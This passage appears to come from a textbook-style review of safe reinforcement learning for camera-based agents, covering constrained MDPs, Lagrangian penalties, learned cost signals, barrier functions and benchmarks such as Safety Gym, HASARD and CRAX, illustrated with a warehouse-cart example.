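Dreamer 4 removes live practice altogether. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a large world model on recorded Minecraft videos, only some of which needed matching keyboard and mouse actions. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions and a reward model to predict the recorded rewards. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on sequences generated by the world model, with a penalty for straying from the policy learned by imitation.

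Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 consecutive actions. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent while using a hundredth of the data. The researchers chose to test learning from recordings partly because letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often unsafe. However, this approach depends on what the recordings contain. If they contain no forklift collisions, the model has no examples from which to learn what a collision looks like or what its consequences are.

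### Learning from a policy that has the state

Pinto and colleagues gave only the critic access to the state. Privileged training can also give a policy that access. This policy learns quickly because it doesn't have to interpret images, and it then helps train a second policy that receives only camera images.

The simplest way to pass on the skill is imitation, where the camera policy learns to copy the privileged policy's actions. This works badly when the right action depends on something out of view. If the privileged cart drives fast past a blind corner because it has the coordinates of every forklift, a camera policy that copies it will also drive fast there, even though its camera can't show whether a forklift is coming. A cart with only a camera should slow down and look.

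In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by passing experience to the camera policy and letting it find its own behaviour. They trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, in simulation to climb steps and hurdles, leap over gaps and crawl under obstacles. The robot stands 26 centimetres high, and its motors are weak for these tasks. Its plastic shell is 3D-printed and its electronics are exposed, so a bad landing can break it.

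The reward was for moving in the commanded direction, up to the commanded speed, plus a small bonus for each step survived. On its own, this reward produced movements that the real robot could not perform, so the researchers added 15 kinds of constraint. Some protect the hardware by limiting the motors' torque, the joints' speed and acceleration, and the force on each foot. Others forbid the knees or body from touching the ground, limit how far the robot rolls sideways, or impose a tidy walking style.

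The formal problem is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent maximises return while keeping costs below a limit. Here the limits apply to how often the robot violates each constraint. To enforce them, the researchers used a method called Constraints as Terminations, which treats each violation as a chance that the episode ends:

δ = the largest, over all constraints, of [ p × violation ÷ recent maximum violation ]

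The fraction cannot exceed 1, and p sets how strict the constraint is. Suppose an action exceeds the torque limit by half the recent maximum, and p is 0.5. Then δ is 0.25, and the rewards from that step onwards count for 25% less. Since rewards are never negative, this always reduces the robot's total. For body collisions and excessive foot forces, p was 1 throughout training, so a severe violation could remove all further reward. For the other constraints, p started lower and rose during training, so the policy had time to learn to jump before the constraints became stricter.

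Training had two stages. In the first, PPO trained a privileged policy that received a map of the ground heights around the robot and the height of any obstacle overhead. The trained policy then produced two million steps of experience, stored with the depth images a camera would have recorded. A depth image gives the distance to each point in view but no colour.

In the second stage, a new policy learned from depth images of 48 by 48 pixels and readings from the robot's joints and body. It used a recurrent network to remember terrain that had passed out of view. Half of each training batch came from the privileged policy's records and half from the new policy's own attempts, and the critic received the privileged information. Because the new policy was also trained by reinforcement learning, rather than by copying the first, it could drop any behaviour that failed without the privileged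 information. The two stages took less than 20 hours in total on one graphics processor.

In simulation, the camera policy did about as well as the privileged one on steps, hurdles and crawling, and slightly worse on gaps. Policies trained by imitation often jumped too weakly or walked straight into the gap. A policy trained with the same amount of computation but from images alone performed poorly on most terrain.

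On most levels, the constrained policy broke the torque limit examined in the main test less than 4% of the time and the limit on sideways roll less than 10% of the time. A version without constraints in the second stage got further over the terrain but broke the limits far more often, and the researchers judged it unfit for the real robot. These figures cover only runs in which the robot completed the level, so they leave out falls, when some of the worst violations probably happen.

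Chane-Sane and colleagues then put the policy on the real Solo-12 without further training and ran 20 trials per obstacle. The robot climbed a 40-centimetre step, one and a half times its own height, in 17 trials. It leapt a 35-centimetre gap in 14 trials and crawled under a bar 20 centimetres above the ground in all 20.

The tests also revealed that neither the simulator nor the constraints included battery current. The policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the battery could supply, and the researchers think this damaged the batteries over the course of the study. Better vision would not have fixed this fault, which is the same kind as a forklift lane missing from the cart's map.

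### Camera-based control in 2025 and 2026

Deep reinforcement learning can now train a drone to race from images, though the results depend heavily on the kind of image. Romero and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to fly from 64 by 64 pixel colour images, without measurements of position or speed. It learned all three of their simulated tracks, while PPO and SAC learned no useful flying in 20 million steps. Training DreamerV3 took about 240 hours, much longer than training either of the others.

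The policy also flew a real drone at up to 9 metres per second. As the drone moved, a computer rendered the view it would have had in the simulated track and sent that to the policy in place of real camera images. The test therefore showed that the policy could handle real aerodynamics and motors, but it did not test real lighting, blur or background clutter.

One of their simulation experiments is relevant to the cart's yellow paint. The reward had no term for where the camera pointed, yet the policy learned to keep the next gate in view. The researchers then trained it with two extra gates beside the track that the drone never had to fly through. The policy divided its view between the real gates and the extra ones, which were useful landmarks for working out the drone's position. As with the opponent's paddle in Pong, the policy may depend on a feature that has no part in the task.

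SkyDreamer flew using a real camera, with all its computing on board. It reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of up to 6 g, which Verraest and colleagues consider comparable to the best conventional systems. A separate network first reduced each frame to a black-and-white mask of the gates. The policy used that mask instead of the raw image, along with readings of the drone's rotation and propeller speeds and a plan of the gate positions. The world model learned to reconstruct the drone's true position and speed instead of images, so the researchers could check its estimates. It also estimated how fast the motors could still turn as the battery ran down, and the drone adjusted its path.

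In its training, an explicit penalty for hitting a gate slowed learning and brought no benefit, because a collision already ended the episode, so the policy could earn no further reward. Without an added term for smooth control, policies often switched the motors between full power and none. That can be the fastest way to fly in simulation, but on a real drone it can overheat the motors or burn them out.

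According to Verraest and colleagues, the drones that have beaten human champions instead locate the corners of the gates, calculate their own position and pass it to a controller. Lee and colleagues' car-racing agent did learn from images by reinforcement learning, but it drove only in a game.

The main approach for robot arms starts with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learns most of its skill by copying recorded demonstrations. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) report in *EXPO-FT* that such models consistently fall short of the reliability that real use requires. Several groups now use reinforcement learning to make them more reliable.

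In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) avoided using the score to retrain the large model. They trained a small network to compress the model's internal features into a short code from which a second network could rebuild them. A small actor and critic then learned from this code on the real robot. On four tasks, including fitting a screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable, a few minutes to a few hours of practice raised success rates and made the hardest part of the task up to three times faster.

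Dong and colleagues' system also relies mostly on the pretrained model, which proposes actions that a small "edit" policy then adjusts. A robot arm using this system learned to thread string lights and plug them in, and to knock a pool ball into a pocket. In both systems, reinforcement learning refines skills that came mainly from imitation, so an unsafe habit could come from the demonstrations as well as from the reward.

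Large models are also slow, and the scene may change while one calculates a movement. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends the EXPO-FT design to handle this delay. The large model calculates an action from an earlier frame, and the edit policy corrects it using the newest frame. On the warehouse cart, such a policy could brake for a forklift that appeared during the large model's calculation, provided its training had included forklifts that appear suddenly.

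## How is safety written into the training signal?

The warehouse cart's designers have to decide how to penalize it for driving in forklift lanes. They can subtract a penalty from the reward for each dangerous step, or they can add up the penalties separately and limit their total.

Suppose the cart finds two routes through a warehouse. The fast route has a return of 10 but a cost of 40, because the cart spends 40 time steps in forklift lanes. The slow route has a return of 7 and a cost of 5.

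### A fixed penalty

With a penalty of w per dangerous step, the fast route scores 10 − 40w and the slow route scores 7 − 5w. The two are equal when w = 3/35, or about 0.086. The fast route scores higher at a penalty of 0.08 (6.8 against 6.6), and the slow route scores higher at 0.09 (6.55 against 6.4). This small increase in the penalty cuts the number of dangerous steps under the best policy from 40 to 5. If the penalty exceeds 1.4, even the slow route scores less than zero, and the cart does best by staying parked.

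The designers can't do this calculation before training, because they don't yet know which routes the cart will find. Ray and colleagues object to fixed penalties for this reason. A designer may know how much danger is acceptable, but can't convert that into the right penalty and check it in advance. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too severe.

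OpenAI suggests choosing the outcome first. The designers pick an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the agent meets it.

### A limit on the total cost

The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the framework behind the training of the Solo-12 robot. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P of reaching each next state after an action, a reward function r, a cost function c, a cost limit d and a discount factor γ. Every policy π has an expected return and an expected total cost:

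J_R(π) = average of [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = average of [ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ]

J_R(π) and J_C(π) are averages over all the episodes the policy π could produce. The agent has to find the policy with the highest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d. A CMDP can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) adapts this problem to camera images. The policy can use only past frames and actions to choose what to do next.

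Their cost total is undiscounted, but some researchers discount the cost. With γ = 0.99, a collision 200 steps into an episode would count only 0.13 times as much as one at the start. *CRAX* defines its limit with discounted costs but applies a stricter test to finished policies, which count as safe only if their undiscounted cost averages less than 25.

Suppose the cart's limit is also 25. Always taking the fast route would exceed the limit, and always taking the slow route would leave 20 of it unused. If the cart takes the fast route with probability p, its average cost is 5 + 35p, which reaches 25 when p = 4/7. The best policy within the limit therefore takes the fast route about 57% of the time, for an average return of 7 + 3 × 4/7 ≈ 8.7.

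### Turning the limit into an adjustable penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so it can't handle a separate limit directly. The standard solution combines the return and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × ( J_C(π) − d )

The number λ, called the multiplier, can be zero or any positive number. Suppose that for every policy an opponent chooses the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. Maximising L against this opponent therefore gives the best policy that respects the limit:

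maximum over π of [ minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

This is easier to solve if λ is fixed first. The term λd is then a constant, so the best policy maximises J_R − λJ_C. If reward and cost have the same discounting, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost.

For the cart, L is 10 − 15λ on the fast route and 7 + 20λ on the slow one. The cart takes the route with the larger L, and the opponent picks the λ that minimizes this value. The two lines cross at λ = 3/35, where both equal about 8.7. This is the return of the best mixed policy, so choosing λ first gives the same answer.

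*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) cites a proof that the two orders agree for CMDPs in general, a property called a zero duality gap. In the cart's case, they agree only if the cart can choose between routes at random. If it had to commit to one route, it would have to take the slow one, for a return of 7. The proof doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on limited data will find the best policy.

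### How PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy

PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods that Ray and colleagues tested, alternates between adjusting the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

1. The current policy runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm records the rewards and costs.
2. The algorithm compares the average episode cost C with the limit and updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)). The step size α controls how quickly λ changes.
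3. PPO updates the policy using two critics, one for return and one for future cost. An action becomes more probable if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage.

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.001, and the cart switches completely to whichever route scores better. It begins on the fast route, where the cost is 15 over the limit, so each batch raises λ by 0.015. After six batches, λ is 0.09 and the cart switches to the slow route. The cost there is 20 under the limit, so λ falls to 0.07 after one batch and the cart switches back. The cart then repeats a cycle of seven batches, four on the fast route and three on the slow one, with an average cost of exactly 25.

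But each policy in the cycle has a cost of either 40 or 5. If the designers stop training at the wrong moment, they get a cart that takes the fast route every time. A real PPO policy changes more gradually and can learn a mixture of routes, but its cost may still swing above and below the limit, so the designers need to measure the cost of the policy they intend to use.

The first six batches also exceeded the limit, so this procedure doesn't keep an agent safe while it learns. Ray and colleagues wanted agents to respect constraints during training too, and recommended measuring the average cost over all of training.

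Hogewind and colleagues apply the same approach to images with a method called Safe SLAC. A world model learns to predict the next frame, the reward and whether a cost will occur. One critic estimates return from the model's latent state, and a safety critic estimates future cost. The actor maximises estimated return minus λ times estimated cost. Raising λ gives predicted cost more weight, but doesn't determine which image features the safety critic uses to predict it. In the painted warehouses, a higher λ could simply make the cart avoid yellow more strictly.

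Other methods handle the limit differently. CRAX includes several of them:

- PPOCost subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, while P3O increases its penalty when the policy breaks the limit.
- FOCOPS, a trust-region method, restricts how far each update can change the policy while also bounding its expected cost.
- PPOSauté, a state-augmentation method, adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's observation, so the agent can become more careful as the allowance runs out.

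The cost function may also change after training, for example if a warehouse moves its forklift lanes. A normal value network then needs extensive retraining, because it mixes information about how the cart moves with information about where costs occur. Girstl and colleagues separate the two. Their network predicts which features the agent will encounter after an action, and a small set of weights converts those features into expected cost. When the hazards move, the algorithm can update those weights without relearning the rest.

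In the tests, the agent adapted within a few interactions, but it received its exact position in a simple two-dimensional grid. A camera-guided cart would need features that distinguish the new lanes, and someone would still have to supply the new costs.

### What an average limit allows

The cart's best policy satisfies the CMDP's constraint, yet it spends 40 steps in forklift lanes in 57% of episodes. The constraint limits only the average cost, so safe episodes can offset dangerous ones. A policy with no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth would also satisfy a limit of 25.

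Stricter constraints reduce how often the cart can take the fast route:

| Constraint | What it requires of the cart | Most frequent use of the fast route | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Episodes average a cost of at most 25 | 57% | 8.7 |
| Chance constraint | At most 10% of episodes cost more than 25 | 10% | 7.3 |
| Conditional value at risk | The costliest 10% of episodes average at most 25 | 5.7% | 7.2 |
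| Almost-sure | Every episode costs at most 25 | Never | 7.0 |
| Per-step, with a limit of zero | No step incurs any cost | Neither route is allowed | 0 if parked |

A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes occur but not how bad they are. If it allows 10% of episodes to be bad, those episodes could each have a cost of 40 or 4,000. Conditional value at risk accounts for severity by averaging the costs of the worst episodes.

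An almost-sure limit rules out the fast route completely but still allows five steps in forklift lanes, and a forklift could hit the cart during any of them. The strict per-step limit prevents this but also rules out the slow route, so the cart can deliver parcels only if it finds a third route.

Despite these differences, limits on average total cost are the most common in practice, and CRAX uses one for that reason. Such a limit may be reasonable for gradual wear on a motor, where total exposure matters, but it poorly describes what people want from a machine that could injure someone in a single step.

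A limit also gives the agent no incentive to become safer once its cost is well below that limit. If the cost stays under the limit, λ falls towards zero and training optimises the policy almost entirely for reward. Hogewind and colleagues criticise a more cautious method, LAMBDA, for staying further below the limit than it has to, because a less cautious policy might earn more reward within the limit. A fixed penalty has other problems, but it always favours lower cost if the return stays the same.

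### Who decides that something dangerous has happened?

All these methods assume that the correct cost is available at each step. In simulation, a program can calculate it exactly from the true state, but only for the events its designers included.

The choice of event that triggers a cost also affects when the agent receives a safety signal. Many driving simulators record a cost only when a collision occurs. A cost critic can learn to associate earlier moments with the collision, but only after the agent has crashed. The cart incurs a cost when it enters a forklift lane, so it can learn to stay out without hitting a forklift.

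A real machine must rely on sensors instead of the simulator's state. A bumper can register contact and a motor can measure its torque, but neither can detect a near miss with a pedestrian. Designers can also overlook a quantity, as happened with Solo-12's battery current.

The safety signal can also come from a learned model. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training vision-language-action models, uses a video world model to predict an action's results. It estimates collision risk from the world model's latent representation, so the policy can learn to avoid collisions by training on predicted sequences.

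As with SafeDreamer, the cost predictions could themselves depend on yellow paint. In a warehouse with red lanes, the policy would then follow an incorrect signal, and further training with that signal would not correct the mistake. If the cost were calculated from a correct map, only the policy would be wrong.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it only moves the alignment problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that someone still has to specify the cost correctly, but reply that researchers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" would transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular product. It seems plausible that people want the same rule in every job, but a camera-based system still has to recognise a human in each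 new setting.

### Using a vision-language model as a safety signal

A vision-language model, which connects images with text, might recognise danger without a detector built for each hazard. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) tested this idea with a method named VLM-Safe-RL. The method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, and keeps its weights fixed during training.

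CLIP compared images of a simulated car with four descriptions of good driving and four of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The policy acted on a list of measurements and never received these images, which is the reverse of the cart's arrangement.

The two sets of descriptions had different uses. The average match with good driving, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gave a reward bonus:

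new reward = r + 0.1 × κ × (good-driving score)

The weight κ, also between 0 and 1, measured how much more closely CLIP matched the frame to one set of descriptions than to the other. With the default settings, a difference of 0.02 in similarity gave a κ of about 0.76, whichever set matched better. The agent could therefore receive nearly as much of the bonus for a dangerous-looking frame as for a safe-looking one.

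The danger score, averaged over many episodes, entered the multiplier update:

λ ← λ + η₁(C − d) + η₂(average danger score − 0.5)

The two step sizes are η₁ and η₂. Tetteh and Fleming expected the danger score to rise before collisions, so that λ would rise earlier than in ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. On their hardest racing track, they reported a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5, within the limit of 25, compared with a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. They also reported fewer catastrophes (episodes with more than four times the permitted cost) in the medium setting of the MetaDrive driving simulator.

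Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, re-examined the method in September and withdrew its main claim. This table gives the percentage of test episodes that were catastrophes in both papers:

| Environment | June: PPO-Lagrangian | June: with CLIP | September: PPO-Lagrangian | September: with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
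| MetaDrive Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 |
| Bullet, car reaching a goal | 7.5 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Hardest racing track | 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The improvement on Medium disappeared, and one appeared on Hard. The September tests used more episodes, fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator each time. On Hard, they also covered ten training runs per method, up from five. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered most.

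The June paper described its tests as held-out, meaning that they used scenarios absent from training. MetaDrive chooses a scenario by dividing a seed number by the size of the scenario pool and taking the remainder. In June, Tetteh and Fleming noticed that the default pool of 100 sent test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 to scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Their stated solution was a pool of 10,000, but this sends the test seeds to the same scenarios, because 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero.

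The September paper acknowledges that all its MetaDrive test scenarios came from the training pool. It also says the earlier tests used a pool of 100, which contradicts the June paper. The racing tests drew starting positions from the training distribution, and Bullet couldn't reproduce a chosen starting position. None of these tests measured how the method performs in unfamiliar scenes.

The September improvement on Hard was 12.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 21.8. All three sets of descriptions gave lower catastrophe rates on Hard than PPO-Lagrangian, so the improvement is less likely to be an accident of wording. However, two groups of runs with the same settings differed by 11.5 points on the four random seeds they shared. Some of the improvement may also have come from the agent driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little return, compared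 with 5.2% without it. On Easy, all three sets of descriptions gave higher catastrophe rates than PPO-Lagrangian.

Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP gave early warning of collisions on the hardest racing track. They compared moments from 1 to 40 steps before a collision with other moments free of contact. Every CLIP score they tested was lower on average before a collision, whereas a useful danger score should usually be higher. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, so whether CLIP gives early warning there is unknown.

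The danger score had almost no influence on the multiplier, so it did not cause the improvement on Hard. With η₂ = 0.01 and an average score of 0.624, it tightened the cost limit by only 0.00124, while the typical gap between actual cost and the limit was 15.2. Averaging the score over whole episodes also removed information about when danger occurred, so even a perfect warning of each collision would have lost most of its value.

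### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The racing results are also a documented case of a misspecified reward, one that gives high scores to behaviour its designers don't want. The return of 31.8 included the CLIP bonus, but it looked like progress because reaching each of the track's seven stages earned 10 points. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the same policies without the bonus, the return was 0.06. Across 1,000 test episodes with several methods, no car completed the first stage.

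If κ stays close to 1, a good-driving score of about 0.6 can add 60 points over a 1,000-step episode, nearly as much as the 70 points for completing all seven stages. The car could collect a large bonus by staying where CLIP's scores were decisive, without getting round the track. Policies trained without CLIP also failed to complete a stage, so the bonus can't be the only reason for the lack of progress, but it raised the reward enough to make failed runs look successful.

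The cost was misleading too. It counted collisions correctly, but policies that travelled further generally had higher costs, so a low cost could mean that a car had barely moved rather than that it had driven safely.

Checking how a training signal scores unwanted behaviour shows whether the signal is wrong or the agent learned badly from a correct one. The CLIP-shaped reward gave a high score to cars that went nowhere, so the reward needed correcting. The learning was at fault in Ray and colleagues' tests, where the cost signal correctly recorded when Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded its limit. It would also be at fault if the cart drove in a red forklift lane and a correct hazard map recorded every step it took there.

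## How safe are camera-based agents in the scenes they trained on?

A correct cost and a sensible limit help only if the trained agent stays within the limit. Researchers usually check this by running new episodes of the training tasks, where the goals and hazards may be in different places but look the same and follow the same rules. In simple navigation tasks, some agents that learn a world model incur almost no cost. In harder tasks, standard methods often give up most of the reward to stay within the limit, or learn nothing useful from images.

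### Predicting cost from camera images

Safe SLAC is the method whose safety critic estimates future cost from a world model's latent state. Hogewind and colleagues train this critic towards a target much like DQN's:

y = c + γ × Q_C(z′, a′)

Here c is the cost the agent just incurred, z′ is the next latent state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The target uses the policy's own next action, rather than the best available one as in DQN, because the critic has to predict what the current policy will do.

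Hogewind and colleagues used the actual cost of each training episode to set the multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost. They found the critic's estimates too biased for this, and agents trained with λ set from those estimates did not become safe.

Safe SLAC was tested on six Safety Gym tasks, in which a robot with a first-person camera has to reach a green goal while avoiding blue and purple hazards. In PointPush1, it also has to push a yellow box to the goal. Each task had three training runs, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode over ten test episodes. Safe SLAC stayed within the limit in nearly all the tasks, with returns similar to or higher than those of LAMBDA, the more cautious method.

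The exception was a task with a four-legged robot, where the return was much higher than with other methods but the average cost was slightly over the limit. Tripling the learning rate of λ lowered both the return and the cost. In PointPush1, the policy was safe but earned little reward, and agents with range sensors did much better. The box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to rely on its memory of the surroundings.

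A limit of 25 still tolerates many violations. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, lowered it to 2. They added a cost predictor and a cost critic to DreamerV3. One version of SafeDreamer trains an actor inside the world model, with a Lagrangian penalty on predicted cost. Another plans before every action:

1. The world model predicts the results of 500 possible sequences of 15 actions, starting from the current latent state.
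2. The planner scales up the predicted cost of each sequence to the length of a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences fall below the limit, the planner ranks those by predicted return. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
4. The planner generates new sequences that resemble the best ones. After six rounds, the robot carries out one action and the planning starts again.

With this scaling, a single predicted step in a hazard counts as a total cost of 1,000 ÷ 15, or about 67, in an episode of 1,000 steps. The planner therefore rejects any sequence with a likely violation, provided that it has enough others to choose from. Huang and colleagues set the limit above zero because the cost predictor can give small positive values even in safe places, so a limit of zero might rule out every sequence.

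Fifteen steps may be too few to foresee a hazard, so a third version also uses the cost critic's longer-range estimates when planning. Planning earned more reward than the trained actor in a task with moving obstacles. The trained actor did better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a technique the planner struggled to discover.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, and gave the agent front and rear cameras. After two million training steps, the version with a trained actor earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost. They had lowered LAMBDA's cost limit to 2 to match their own agent's, so a looser limit doesn't explain the difference.

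They also compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, which ignores cost, on two racing tasks:

| Task | DreamerV3 return | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer return | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing, viewed from above, with a cost for skidding | 775.1 | 580.1 | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne, first-person view, with barriers and fences to avoid | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

The car could avoid skidding with almost no loss of reward, but avoiding barriers reduced the return by about a fifth. An average cost of 0.43 per episode is very low, but it still adds up to about four units over ten episodes.

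SafeDreamer's success depended heavily on image reconstruction and on the size of the latent state. This makes sense, because a planner can't avoid a hazard that is missing from the world model's compressed description of the scene.

### Safe now, but about to be unsafe

The warehouse cart can have a cost of zero even when it can no longer avoid a violation. Suppose it is 1.5 metres from a forklift lane, travelling towards it at 2 metres per second, and can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it will enter the lane whatever the policy does.

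*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that satisfies the constraints now. The feasible set contains the states from which the current policy will keep satisfying them at every later step. The feasible set therefore depends on the policy. At 3 metres from the lane, the cart is in the feasible set only if its policy brakes in time.

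Feasibility is hard to judge from an image, because the same frame could come from a slow cart that can still stop or a fast one that can't. FCSRL, a method described in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), addresses this by requiring the network's learned representation of the scene to be consistent with how the state changes and with feasibility. This should encourage the network to keep information about approaching danger, even before it produces a cost.

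Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, tried to keep an agent safe at every step by adapting an idea from control theory. A barrier function B gives each state a number, which is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. It also has to satisfy a condition on how the number changes:

B(next) − B(now) + α × B(next) > 0

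In the simplest case, α is a fixed positive number. With α = 0.25, the condition requires B(next) to be greater than 0.8 × B(now). If the cart's current value is 0.5, the next has to be above 0.4. The cart can move closer to a hazard, but its value can't drop below zero, so it never enters an unsafe state. If it starts in an unsafe state with a value of −0.5, the next value has to be above −0.4, so the cart must move back towards safety.

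Classical versions of this method require a known model of the machine's movements and a map of the unsafe regions. Zhan and colleagues replaced both with learned predictions. Their world model works from 64 by 64 pixel frames, and a safety predictor labels its latent states as safe or unsafe. The predictor learns these labels from a detector that reports violations during training. Another network learns B, and the algorithm penalises it for breaking any of the three conditions. The same penalty trains the policy to take actions that keep B positive.

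On all six Safety Gym tasks, this method had a lower test cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC. Its total cost over training was also lower in every task except PointGoal2, a harder navigation task. Its returns were usually similar or better, though its return in PointPush1 was also low. The cost comparison may favour this method somewhat, because it pushes violations towards zero, whereas LAMBDA and Safe SLAC only try to keep the cost under a limit, normally 25.

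The learned barrier also lacks the formal guarantee of a classical one. The condition applies to the expected next state, the camera shows only part of the scene, and the safety predictor can mislabel an image. Zhan and colleagues consider some violations unavoidable with a single forward camera in an unknown environment.

Neither the barrier method paper nor Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer paper compares the two methods directly. SafeDreamer had an extra camera and twice as much training on most tasks, so the published results don't establish which is safer.

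### HASARD: six games at three levels

HASARD tests safety in more varied situations. Its six games, each lasting up to 60 seconds, have different objectives and costs:

- In Armament Burden, the agent delivers weapons and incurs a cost for carrying too much.
- In Volcanic Venture, it jumps between platforms to collect items and has to stay off the lava.
- In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and has to avoid poison.
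- In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets close to bystanders.
- In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for damaging falls.
- In Detonator's Dilemma, it shoots explosive barrels without harming itself or the creatures walking past.

Higher levels are faster or add new difficulties, such as moving platforms and acid pits. Tomilin and colleagues designed every game so that an agent can always avoid costs.

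Six versions of PPO were trained for 500 million steps, with five runs each. The most reliable was PPO-PID, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian. It adjusts λ according to how far the cost is over the limit, how much excess has built up and how quickly the cost is changing. This table compares PPO-PID with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. Each result gives the reward, then the cost.

| Game | Cost limit | PPO, Level 1 | PPO-PID, Level 1 | PPO, Level 3 | PPO-PID, Level 3 |
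|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.7 / 109 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 2.0 / 118 | 2.8 / 33.9 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 51.6 / 173 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 42.2 / 348 | 25.8 / 49.0 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.8 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 4.9 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 13.5 / 5.1 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 34.9 / 84.4 | 14.5 / 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 243 / 476 | 232 / 43.9 | 487 / 894 | 54.0 / 49.6 |
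| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 29.7 / 14.3 | 26.5 / 5.3 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 20.5 / 4.9 |

Across all three levels, PPO-PID met the cost limit in nine of the 18 cases and exceeded it by no more than 5% in the others, so it controlled the average cost quite accurately. But the limits are generous, and an agent that meets the limit of 5 in Collateral Damage may still harm bystanders regularly.

At Level 1, PPO-PID earned between 55% and 95% of PPO's reward. At Level 3, it earned only 25% of PPO's reward in Remedy Rush and 11% in Precipice Plunge, but it earned more than PPO in Armament Burden. Carrying too much slows the agent down, so staying within the limit probably helped it deliver weapons.

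Subtracting a fixed penalty gave much less predictable results. At Level 3 of Remedy Rush, this version had a reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02, so it had learned to do almost nothing. In Detonator's Dilemma, it had a reward of 50 and a cost of 19.8, about as unsafe as PPO.

Some of the difficulty came from interpreting the images. Tomilin and colleagues replaced the ordinary image in Armament Burden with one that gave each type of object its own fixed colour. At Level 2, this raised PPO-PID's reward by 21%, while its safety cost stayed similar. Adding distance information to the image in Precipice Plunge raised PPO's reward by 34%.

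Training on the levels in sequence also helped. PPO-PID reached a final reward of 18.8 at Level 3 of Remedy Rush after 100 million steps on each level in turn, compared with 6.7 after 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. Both policies stayed under the cost limit. Much of the missing reward at Level 3 was therefore due to poor learning rather than the safety constraint.

### CRAX: the same tasks with and without a camera

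Agents in *CRAX*, which appeared in June 2026, can learn from either a camera or a vector of readings from the robot's body, range sensors and a compass, so researchers can compare the two. The main tests used the vectors, with eight environments at three levels, 500 million training steps and ten runs per method. A method passed in an environment if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. The table shows the percentage of environments in which each method passed. The last column shows in how many of the 24 combinations of environment and level the method earned the highest reward of any that passed.

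| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with a cost penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
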